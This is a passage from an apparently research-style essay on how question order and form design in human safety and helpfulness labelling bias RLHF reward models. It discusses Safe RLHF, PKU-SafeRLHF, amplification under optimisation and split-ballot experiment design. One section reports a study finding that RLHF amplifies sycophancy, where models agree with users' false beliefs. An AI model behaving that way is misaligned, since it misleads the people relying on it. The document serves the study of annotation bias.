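An earlier experiment by the same group, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), seemed to show a much larger order effect. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. They labelled 41.3% as hate speech when they chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on one screen.

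However, whether people saw the second question depended on their answer to the first, as Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a presentation of the preliminary results. When the hate speech question came first, only people who answered no saw the question on offensive language. When the offensive language question came first, only people who answered yes saw the question on hate speech, so anyone in that group who considered a tweet hateful but not offensive could not record that view.

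This rule also changed which answer was quicker. "Yes" was quicker when the hate speech question came first, and "no" was quicker when the offensive language question came first. Survey respondents sometimes give a false answer to avoid follow-up questions, and the results fit that incentive. Annotators used the hate speech label more often when "yes" ended the task, and gave fewer tweets either label when "no" ended it. The separate rates for the two labels add up to 82% of tweets with hate speech first and 73% with offensive language first. The 7-point gap in hate speech labels therefore combines the effect of order with the effect of skipping questions.

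Safety forms often ask for a harm category only after a rater marks a response unsafe, so a rater in a hurry can save time by marking it safe.

The order of the tweets made a larger difference than the order of the questions. The experiment used only 20 tweets, some clearly more hateful than others. Annotators labelled the middling ones as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This contrast effect could matter for safety teams that group the worst outputs for review.

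A 2024 follow-up by Beck and colleagues, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, examined how labels changed during a session. *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's 2025 dissertation, which includes both studies, reports that annotators became significantly less likely to label a tweet as hateful or offensive as they completed more of the task, though the effect was small. This supports the idea that the lower rates on the second pass in Kern and colleagues' experiment were partly due to session length.

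Annotation studies do not yet routinely control for these effects. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about hateful and offensive language, lists task set-up and item order among the influences it did not account for.

### People and AI judges can shift in opposite directions

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a reason to be cautious about using AI judges as a cheap way to test a safety form before giving it to people. The researchers had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, and compared the results with the human labels from 2023.

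Asking for the offensive language and hate speech labels together lowered people's rate of offensive language labels by about 6 points. For the AI models, asking for both in one prompt raised that rate by 2.7 points when offensive language came first and by 1.1 points when hate speech came first. Putting offensive language first raised the models' rate of hate speech labels by 3 points but lowered people's rate by 1.4 points.

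The models varied widely around these averages. Asking for both labels in one prompt, with offensive language first, raised hate speech labels by an average of 2.3 points compared with separate prompts, but the standard deviation across models was about 6 points. A developer using AI judges would therefore need to test the particular model.

Repeating the same task would not reveal the problem. When a model relabelled the tweets under the same design, median agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Median agreement was 0.76 when the design changed.

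### Separating helpfulness from harmlessness

The hate speech experiments show that one harm question can affect answers to another, but AI developers also need to know whether judgements of harm and helpfulness affect each other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent such effects by collecting the two judgements separately.

Their annotators first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked two responses to the same prompt for harmlessness and for helpfulness, and were told to judge these two qualities independently. In the paper's example, someone asks how to become a serial killer, and one response refuses while the other complies. The researchers expect annotators to rank the refusal as more harmless and the other response as more helpful.

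The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a second model, the cost model, which gives each response a score C, positive if it is harmful and negative if it is safe. For each pair, the penalty is:

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C₁) − log σ(s₂ · C₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the scores of the two responses, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Reinforcement learning then increases the helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. A mistaken safety label directly affects the last two terms, and it may also influence the ranking that the annotator gives next, which determines the first term.

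Dai and colleagues compared this method with asking for a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the single preference. Researchers checking a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate labels but under 80% of the single ones. Annotators still often disagreed on the separate questions. If random choices would match half the time, the three agreement rates are about 38%, 33% and 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

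The researchers argue that asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately keeps the tension between them from biasing annotators' answers. Higher agreement can't establish that, because narrow questions are easier to agree on than broad ones. Agreement on helpfulness would also rise if everyone marked a response as unsafe and then ranked it lower for helpfulness. The group that gave a single preference had apparently labelled safety first too, since its procedure differed only in the final question.

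### PKU-SafeRLHF: a harm label that stays on the screen

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger dataset from the same university, made the earlier answer more prominent. It contains safety labels for 265,000 pairs of prompts and responses, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, as well as 166,800 preferences. Annotators compared two responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and gave a single preference that traded one off against the other.

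When annotators compared responses for helpfulness, they could still see each response's safety label from the first stage, along with comments from GPT-4, so they did not need to remember the harm verdict.

According to the guidelines, safety is independent of the three standards for helpfulness, which are accuracy, information and instruction following. Their example is correct and complete instructions for making a bomb, which would meet all three standards perfectly but be very unsafe. An annotator who follows this rule should sometimes rank a dangerous response as the more helpful one.

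Two published examples show how hard it is to tell whether annotators managed this. In one, a user facing a lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The first response suggests a method, and the second warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The second won on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The first may have lost on helpfulness because it was labelled unsafe, or because a lawyer is more useful to someone who wants to settle a lawsuit. In the other example, a user wants to steal government secrets, and both responses offer advice. Annotators labelled both unsafe, and one won on helpfulness while the other won on harmlessness. These results are what one would expect if safety labels influenced helpfulness judgments only when the two responses had different labels, but two examples chosen as illustrations can't establish that.

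The project's agreement figures do not settle the question. Annotators agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but GPT-4 had already recommended safety labels to them and also did the first quality check. Some of that agreement may come from the recommendations, as it may have for the raters of health conversations who saw GPT-4's suggestions.

Ji and colleagues also compared language models trained on the two kinds of preference. Those trained on separate preferences had higher win rates against their untrained versions in all six comparisons. For one model, the win rate on harmlessness was 94.0% with separate preferences and 88.6% with single ones. But the researchers used Safe RLHF for the separate preferences and ordinary RLHF for the single ones, so the training method may account for the difference.

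### How later projects use these labels

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 reuse these labels or build on the method behind them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) starts from Safe RLHF's separate preferences and aims to add a formal guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit. The guarantee depends on a cost function learned from the harm labels, so it can't correct annotators' bias in those labels.

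*Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) uses 9,733 PKU-SafeRLHF examples for training and testing. It includes only harmless examples on which the preference and safety goals agree. This avoids conflicting goals, but the filter can't separate two judgements that really agree from two that agree because one influenced the other.

*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains on a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF and on Anthropic's older HH-RLHF dataset. In HH-RLHF, workers chose the more helpful response in one set of conversations. In another set, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Because the tasks were separate, a harm question could not affect a helpfulness answer about the same pair, but the data do not record how helpful people found the responses in the second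 set.

### One useful answer in both orders

Suppose a user asks an AI system how to open a padlock without its key. Response A gives clear steps that work, while Response B declines and suggests a locksmith. The user may have lost the key or may be planning a theft, so reasonable raters could disagree about whether A is harmful. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF standards, raters should prefer A for helpfulness and B for harmlessness.

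Raters who mark harm first may find it harder to call A the more helpful response, because they have just linked it to theft and may not want to praise something they have just condemned. The effect could also go the other way. Raters asked only about helpfulness have nowhere else to record their concern about theft, so some may mark A down for it. If there is a separate harm question, they may feel free to give A credit for its clear steps, much as people rated a restaurant higher overall when they had already marked down its service.

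A rater who scores helpfulness first and has just praised response A may hesitate to label it unsafe, either to be consistent or because their good impression of it affects the safety judgment. But to judge A helpful, the rater has to notice that its steps would work, and steps that work are also useful to a thief. Rating helpfulness first could therefore make A seem more dangerous.

Either effect should be stronger for the padlock than for the bomb, since almost everyone will label bomb instructions unsafe whatever they answered beforehand. If raters must also choose an overall winner, a written rule may affect their choice more than the order of the questions, as with ImageReward's rule that the less toxic image wins.

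| Prediction | Tested on people? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marking harm first lowers the helpfulness rating | No | The refusal won on both counts in the bribery example, but there was no comparison group |
| Marking harm first raises the helpfulness rating | No | People who had already recorded a fault gave restaurants kinder overall ratings |
| Rating helpfulness first makes a harm label less likely | No | Halo experiments in which liking a person changed other ratings |
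| Rating helpfulness first makes a harm label more likely | No | None; the prediction rests on the fact that accurate instructions can be more dangerous |
| One harm question changes the answer to another | Yes | Hate speech was 1.4 points less common when it came second; offensive language barely changed |
| Putting two harm labels on one screen changes their rates | Yes | Offensive language fell by about 7 points |
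| Harm labels become less common during a session | Yes | A small but significant decline |

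## What an order effect does to the reward model

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons only need to consider order effects that change how often raters choose each output. Some effects that shift average scores a lot disappear in a comparison, and some that barely shift the averages change which output raters choose.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that don't

Suppose a rater's overall judgement of a poster is a weighted sum of its qualities plus a constant:

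overall = c + w₁ · looks + w₂ · fit

The weights w₁ and w₂ express how much looks and fit to the brief count, and c reflects how generous the rater is in general. When the rater compares posters A and B, the difference is:

overall(A) − overall(B) = w₁ · (looks of A − looks of B) + w₂ · (fit of A − fit of B)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores affects the choice, so a constant added to both drops out. Scoring the parts first therefore leaves the labels the same if it makes raters equally more generous to both posters, but changes them if it changes the weights raters give the parts.

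In this example, poster A scores 6 for looks and 4 for fit (instruction following), and poster B scores 4 for looks and 5 for fit. The table starts with weights of 0.3 for looks and 0.7 for fit, then changes one thing at a time.

| Effect of scoring looks first | Overall, A | Overall, B | Difference | Raters who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 4.70 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| Both posters gain 0.2 points | 4.80 | 4.90 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
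| Both weights halve | 2.30 | 2.35 | −0.05 | 48.8% |
| Weights move to 0.45 and 0.55 | 4.90 | 4.55 | 0.35 | 58.7% |

These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Nobody has measured how far scoring looks first moves raters' weights.

In the second row, the average of the two overall scores rises by 0.2 points and the labels stay the same. The average rises by less than 0.1 points in the last row, but the winner changes. A study that compares only average scores could therefore miss the more harmful effect. Halving both weights weakens the preference but can't reverse it.

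Poster A becomes the favourite once looks make up more than a third of the total weight. A shift in weights can change the likely winner only when each poster is better on one criterion, because a poster that was better on both would win under any positive weights.

Only some of the order effects found in other fields would cancel in comparisons. Essay raters who scored the parts first gave overall scores about 0.2 points higher than raters who gave only an overall score, which would not affect comparisons if every essay gained equally. In the restaurant experiments, extra questions raised only the scores for bad visits, which narrows the gap between good and bad visits. The closest evidence of a change in how raters weight different qualities comes from the crowdworkers who rated computer-written sentences. Their overall ratings followed naturalness when they answered all the questions together,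 and informativeness when they answered them separately.

A reward model trained on comparisons reproduces the weights in the labels. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show this for a simple case in a survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. With enough varied pairs from the raters in the table's last row, the estimated weights would approach 0.45 and 0.55. The constant may even vary between briefs, because the zero level of such a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

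### When developers train on scores

Some reward models learn to predict raters' scores directly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats each rating as the exact value of the reward. Adding 0.2 points to every rating therefore raises every prediction by the same amount.

Adding the same constant to every reward is often harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most. It matters when the exact reward has a meaning. For example, if developers keep only posters that score at least 4.75, both posters fail in the table's first row and pass in the second.

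An order effect also matters when developers combine scores from different orders. Suppose parts-first raters give poster A 4.80, while overall-only raters give poster B 4.70. A ranks higher in the combined data, although each group would have preferred B if it had scored both.

The absolute level of the score matters in Safe RLHF's cost model too, because zero separates safe responses from harmful ones. If an earlier question makes raters more likely to call any response unsafe, the rankings may stay the same while the boundary moves.

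### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more labels in the same order makes developers more certain of an estimate that the order effect has contaminated. With 100 parts-first labels for the two posters, developers would expect about 58.7% to favour poster A, give or take 10 percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to about 1 point, but the estimate is still centred on 58.7%, 11 points above the overall-only figure.

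Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about raters under stress, a source of bias they propose but have not yet tested. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors with a mean of zero, but it does not remove a shift in one direction. If a fraction f of the labels carries a shift of δ, the combined figure moves by f · δ. Mixing equal numbers of parts-first and overall-only labels would halve the 11-point shift, but only because half the labels come from another order.

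Checking the reward model against held-out labels would not expose the problem if raters produced those labels in the same order, because a model that had learned the contaminated weights would predict them well.

Accuracy can also understate the damage from wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained two reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. When a tenth of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive, and halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

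Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by how clear the winner was. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. An order effect should also change labels on close pairs most often. However, it would reverse only some of those labels, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, so the experiment probably overstates the damage an order effect would do.

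### How optimisation can enlarge the shift

In the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, the odds that the trained generator makes poster A rather than poster B are:

new odds = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A small penalty β for moving away from the starting model turns a modest difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. If the generator starts out equally likely to make either poster, A's share of the two becomes:

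| Penalty β | Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | Weights of 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 97.1% |

At the lowest penalty, an 11-point shift in the labels produces a 70-point shift in the output. A real generator could make posters other than these two, so it might also move towards posters that are more beautiful than A and follow the brief even less closely.

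An experiment with a planted bias found this kind of amplification. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, added signatures to AI responses, using first names that suggested a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour particular signatures. On average, the bias was strong enough that an annotator would choose the favoured signature about 73% of the time between otherwise equal responses. The researchers then trained a language model on the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. The model's probability of using the favoured signature rose from about 0.5 to 0.96.

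Optimisation enlarges only some biases. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that optimisation increases a behaviour when that behaviour is correlated with high reward among the responses the starting model already gives. Their analysis assumes unlimited preference data, so a shortage of labels can't be the cause of this increase.

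The researchers also tested the prediction with public reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a false belief, answers that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

Giving more weight to looks would make posters more beautiful only if the generator's posters vary in beauty and the prettier ones score higher overall. If nearly all its posters were already beautiful, their beauty could increase only a little. These studies concern signatures and agreement, so we can only infer that optimisation would amplify a shift caused by question order.

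### What reward models trained on different formats show

Some developers still use parts-first data for reward models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes training a search assistant with annotators who score each response on dimensions such as factual grounding, safety and format before comparing responses side by side. The developers use both the scores and the comparisons for reward modelling.

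Researchers have compared models trained on different label formats, but not models trained on labels collected with different question orders. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores for single responses and, independently, choices between pairs. The two formats gave different results in 58% of 500 human comparisons, counting ties as a separate answer.

They then trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human ones, and had each model pick the best of several responses. When people judged the picks by direct comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved on the original system by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored the picks instead, the improvements were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained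 model. The label format can therefore influence the trained system, and testing in the same format can favour that system.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, had an AI annotator label responses in six ways, keeping the instructions and the number of pairs constant. They trained a language model on each set of labels with DPO and averaged its results over several benchmarks. Simple scoring of one response at a time gave the best average, 43.45, compared with 41.47 for simple pairwise scoring. Among the pairwise formats that asked for explanations, replacing general guidelines with detailed ones lowered the average from 41.23 to 40.33. *AIR* suggests that a checklist may narrow what the annotator considers. That resembles a change in weights, but the study didn't measure weights, and human annotators may respond differently.

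HelpSteer2-Preference is a closer match in human data because raters both scored and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferred answers. Training on helpfulness scores gave 93.0% accuracy, and the best model trained only on comparisons reached 92.7%. Training on scores first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7%. In early experiments, converting scores into comparisons worked less well than collecting comparisons directly.

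Either format can evidently train a good reward model. But every rater gave scores before preferences, so any carry-over affects all the comparison data. Training one reward model on parts-first labels and another on overall-only labels for the same outputs would settle whether the order affects the reward model. The closest evidence available is the hate speech study, where models trained on labels from different screen designs differed only slightly in accuracy.

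### Whether a better model of raters could absorb the effect

An obvious objection is that developers need not treat every label as an equally good reading of quality, since many training methods already model raters' errors. One common method gives each rater a reliability b:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b · (r(A) − r(B)))

A less reliable rater has a smaller b and chooses more randomly. A smaller b can account for the halved weights in the first table but not the changed ones, because the overall-only difference is −0.10, the parts-first difference is 0.35, and multiplying by a positive b can't change a number's sign.

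Ferrara and colleagues use a more flexible model that gives each annotator a separate bias towards a chosen attribute. They prove that the labels can reveal how annotators' biases differ but not what the average bias is. If every annotator shares a bias, the labels look exactly as they would if the attribute really made responses better.

The parts-first poster labels have the same ambiguity. Raters may weight looks at 0.45 and fit at 0.55, or they may weight them at 0.3 and 0.7, with question order adding 0.15 to looks and taking 0.15 from fit. Both explanations predict the same choice rate for every pair of posters, so no number of parts-first labels can distinguish them.

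This is one case of a wider problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires assumptions about how they make decisions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) likewise concludes that a biased and an unbiased user can behave identically in different environments, and recommends intervention over observation. Randomising the question order is one such intervention.

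Ferrara and colleagues removed 81% to 95% of the shift in their signature experiment, but they had to supply the missing information by naming the attribute in advance and keeping its frequency at the starting model's level. That makes sense for a signature, which has nothing to do with quality. The same correction applied to looks would also remove any real preference for beautiful posters.

If developers vary the order and record it, they can estimate its effect directly. Let z be 1 for a parts-first label and 0 for an overall-only label, and let Δ be A's score minus B's:

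P(A preferred to B) = σ((w₁ + z · g₁) · Δlooks + (w₂ + z · g₂) · Δfit)

Developers can estimate w₁ and w₂ from the overall-only labels, then use the parts-first labels to estimate g₁ and g₂, the changes due to order. The pairs must contain different mixtures of looks and fit. If every label is parts-first (z = 1), developers can estimate only the sums w₁ + g₁ and w₂ + g₂, which brings back the original ambiguity.

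Varying the question order without recording it is not enough. If half the poster labels came from each order, A would win 53.1% of the time, and a standard reward model would score it about 0.12 points higher than B. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' answers but is missing from the training data, such as an unrecorded question order. Their method estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Developers could take a wide range as a sign that something is missing, but they couldn't tell from it that the question order was what was missing.

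Developers cannot count on working out afterwards which order raters used. Raters who always work in one order are, in effect, a hidden type of annotator, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that comparisons between two responses cannot identify such types.

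## How to measure the effect of earlier ratings

A team can't measure how question order affected its labels if every rater answered in the same order, so it has to vary the questionnaire between raters. It can do this with a split-ballot experiment, a design from opinion polling that randomly assigns people to different versions or orders of the same questionnaire.

### Four groups of raters

For the poster task, the team would randomly assign each rater to one of four groups.

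| Group | What its raters do |
|---|---|
| Overall-only | Choose the better poster in each pair |
| Criteria-only | Read a description of looks and fit to the brief once, then only choose the better poster in each pair |
| Whole-first | Read the same description, then for each pair choose the better poster before scoring looks and fit |
| Parts-first | Read the same description, then for each pair score looks and fit before choosing the better poster |

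Everyone judges the same pairs for the same hourly pay, and the guidelines differ only in whether they describe the two criteria.

Suppose the prettier poster wins 60% of the choices in the overall-only group, 54% in the criteria-only group, 53% in the whole-first group and 45% in the parts-first group. The contamination is −15 points, the change from overall-only (60%) to parts-first (45%). Reading the criteria accounts for 6 of those points (60 to 54), and scoring the posters against them accounts for the other 9 (54 to 45).

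The gap between whole-first and parts-first raters, 8 points here, measures the effect of order, since both groups answer the same questions. It is the relevant comparison for a project that needs the part scores anyway and only has to decide where to put them. The gap understates the contamination if whole-first raters already judge with the coming questions in mind. Comparing whole-first with criteria-only raters helps measure that anticipation, combined with any tiredness from the extra work. Those two groups have done the same things before choosing on the first pair, so a large difference there would suggest a fault in the random assignment.

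Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe an experiment that compared a decision made alone with one made after an earlier question. People learned, with feedback, which kinds of face tended to belong to "good guys" and "bad guys", and decided whether to attack or withdraw. For faces that were more likely to be bad, people attacked 69% of the time when they only made the decision, and 59% of the time when they first had to say which group the face belonged to. After calling a face bad, they still attacked only 63% of the time, so the drop didn't come just from people who had called it good. The researchers could tell that 59% was low because they had the decision-only condition to compare it with.

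Parts-first work takes longer, so more raters may quit. If careless raters are the most likely to quit, the remaining parts-first raters will seem more careful than the other groups for reasons unrelated to order. The team should therefore report how many raters in each group finished.

### Four measures of change

The simplest measure is the change in the share of raters who prefer poster A:

change in share = p(A, parts-first) − p(A, overall-only)

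This works only if "A" means the same kind of poster in every pair. If A is whichever poster the software listed first, a shift towards beauty will raise A's share in some pairs and lower it in others, and the average change will stay close to zero. The team could define A as the more beautiful poster, using scores from a panel that takes no other part in the experiment. Ideally, different panel members would score looks and fit, so that one person's impression can't influence both scores.

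The panel's scores are also needed for the second measure, the change in the correlation between a part and the whole, because the overall-only group gives no part scores and a parts-first rater's mistakes can affect both of that rater's answers. When the overall judgement is a score, the team correlates it with the panel's score for looks in each group, then compares the two correlations with Fisher's z test:

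z(r) = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

test statistic = (z(r₁) − z(r₂)) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

The transformation is needed because the sampling error of a correlation shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. If the observations are independent, a statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

A correlation can also change because raters have become more or less erratic, so the third measure looks at the weights directly. With several groups and dimensions, the earlier model of how order changes raters' weights becomes:

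P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ (w_d + g_dk) · Δ_d)

Here w_d is the overall-only group's weight for dimension d, g_dk (the group-by-dimension interaction) is the change in that weight in group k, and Δ_d comes from the panel's scores. The team tests whether g_dk differs from zero, then checks each dimension's share of the total weight, because only a change in relative weights can reverse a preference.

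Teams that use preferences to compare AI models also need to know whether the ranking changes. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of models that keep their order (C) and the pairs that swap (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the checklist experiment on AI responses, four of the ten pairs of sources swapped places, so τ was 0.2, though chance may explain some of the swaps. To estimate how much reordering chance produces, a team can repeatedly split its overall-only raters into random halves and calculate τ between the two halves' rankings.

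Testing four measures on several dimensions raises the odds that at least one result will be significant by chance, so the team should choose one main measure before collecting any labels.

### How many labels the experiment needs

For a change in a share, the number of independent labels per group is approximately:

n = 7.85 · 2p̄(1 − p̄) / d²

Here p̄ is the average of the two shares and d is the difference between them. With the constant 7.85, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% requires about 4,360 labels per group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that even this small shift moves the reward model's fitted gap between two responses by about 0.12. A shift that recurs across many prompts gives one kind of response a steady advantage.

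Labels from the same rater are not independent, because someone who likes beautiful posters will keep choosing them. The usual correction is the Kish design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of labels per rater, and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With 40 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.95, so the number of labels required rises from 4,360 to about 12,900.

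| Shift in A's share | Independent labels per group | Labels per group at 40 per rater, ρ = 0.05 | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 53% | 4,360 | 12,900 | 322 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,570 | 4,620 | 116 |
| 50% to 60% | 390 | 1,150 | 29 |

Collecting more labels from each rater is a poor substitute for recruiting more raters. To detect the three-point shift, a team could use 632 raters per group with 10 labels each, or about 6,300 labels per group. With 200 labels each, it would still need 239 raters and almost 48,000 labels per group. However many labels each rater gives, each group needs at least about 218 raters (4,360 × 0.05).

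The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this kind of correlation among RLHF raters, so a team should estimate it in a pilot. They also warn that raters at the same company may resemble one another. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The best protection is to split each company's raters among all four groups, so differences between companies affect every group alike.

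Detecting a change in correlation can take fewer observations. A rise from 0.55 to 0.70 needs about 256 independent pairs of ratings per group, where a pair is one overall score and the panel's score for the same output. The formula is n = 2 · 7.85 / (z(r₁) − z(r₂))² + 3, where the transformed correlations are z(r₁) = 0.618 and z(r₂) = 0.867. Repeated ratings from one person increase this number too. The simple design effect may not fit correlations well, so it is safer to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole raters and whole posters many times and repeating the analysis each time.

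A null result is informative only if the experiment was large enough. With 12,900 labels per group, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so a result near zero would rule out a shift of 5 points. With a tenth as many labels, the margin would be nearly 7 points.

### An equality test for two yes-or-no questions

Projects that ask two yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response is harmful and whether it is helpful, can run a further check. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived it from a model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory, in which the order of measurements can affect their results. The model makes no claim about physics in the brain. It predicts that the share of people who answer yes to one question and no to the other will be the same in both orders:

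p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes) = p(B yes, A no) + p(B no, A yes)

The left side comes from people who answered question A first, and the right side from people who answered B first. To test the prediction, researchers take the difference between the two sides, q, and divide it by its standard error:

z = q / √(p(1 − p)(1/N₁ + 1/N₂))

Here p is the share of people with mixed answers in the two groups combined, and N₁ and N₂ are the group sizes. In a 1997 Gallup poll, half the respondents said whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy before answering the same question about Al Gore, and half answered in the opposite order. The table covers those who answered yes or no to both questions.

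| Considered honest | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Mixed answers in total | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Question order clearly affected the ratings. Clinton's rating was 53% when the question about him came first and 59% when it came second, while Gore's was 76% first and 67% second. But the share of mixed answers barely changed (z = −0.11), so a form can pass the test and still have order effects.

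The test is more useful for checking whether anything besides the order differed between the groups. The prediction assumes that only the answer to the previous question changes the context of the next one. In a 1999 poll about two banned baseball players, interviewers gave some background on each player just before asking about him. Mixed answers made up 34% of the total in one order and 19% in the other (z = 5.3). According to Inside Science, the equality also failed, as predicted, in a survey with a third question between the two. If a safety form fails the test, the team should look for a help text, an AI suggestion or an extra item that appears with one of the questions. The test doesn't work on forms that skip the second question after certain answers to the first.

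Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the prediction on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. If the equality holds, when one kind of mixed answer rises, the other should fall by the same amount. The correlation between the two changes was −0.82, and Busemeyer and Wang add that traditional anchoring models could not reproduce the pattern. Single surveys are much weaker evidence. The Clinton and Gore data are compatible with a true departure from equality of nearly 6 points, and one of Wang and Busemeyer's experiments, with 224 people, passed the test despite a departure of 7.6 points.

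Passing the test also doesn't establish that the quantum model is right. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) gives an example of data that satisfy the equality but break other equations required by the simplest version of the model. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to the 2014 study with a class of models based on ordinary probability. A labelling team can use the equality to check its form without deciding which model is right.

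### Why each rater should use only one order

Having every rater work in both orders cancels out differences in taste between raters, because each person serves as their own comparison, but the first order carries over into the second. A rater who has scored looks and fit for 40 pairs still has those criteria in mind when later giving only overall ratings.

Suppose the true contamination is c, and a fraction k of it persists when raters stop scoring the parts. Raters who start with overall-only choices and then move to parts-first will show the full difference, c. Those who start parts-first will show only (1 − k) · c, because their later "overall-only" choices are contaminated too. If half of the raters follow each sequence, the average is:

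estimated contamination = c · (1 − k/2)

If the true contamination is minus 15 points and 60% of it persists, the measured effect would be minus 10.5 points. Balancing the two sequences doesn't remove this error, because carryover affects only one of them.

Asking raters for an overall judgement of the same pair twice, before and after the part ratings, creates other problems. Some raters will repeat their first choice to be consistent. Others may change it because of the questions in between, which is the effect of interest, or because they were undecided. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested such a sequence with 325 people and 12 sets of issues. They report support for their prediction that people give the same answer when asked a question twice in a row, but are less certain to do so if they answer a related question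 in between.

A team can keep most of the benefit of repeated measurement by starting all raters in the overall-only condition. After the first session, it randomly selects half of them to switch to parts-first, while the rest stay in overall-only. To estimate the effect of the switch, the team subtracts the other raters' change between sessions from the switchers' change, which removes the effects of practice and boredom that both halves share. No rater sees the part questions before making overall-only choices, so those questions can't influence those choices.

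### Separating order effects from ordinary inconsistency

People also change their minds when nothing about the task has changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that gap could be due to chance.

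A rater who chooses poster A in one order and poster B in the other may not have been influenced by the order. On these figures, about a third of choices would change even if the order stayed the same. To show an order effect, a study would need to find more changes when the order is switched than when the task is repeated in the same order, or find that switching the order shifts choices mainly in one direction.

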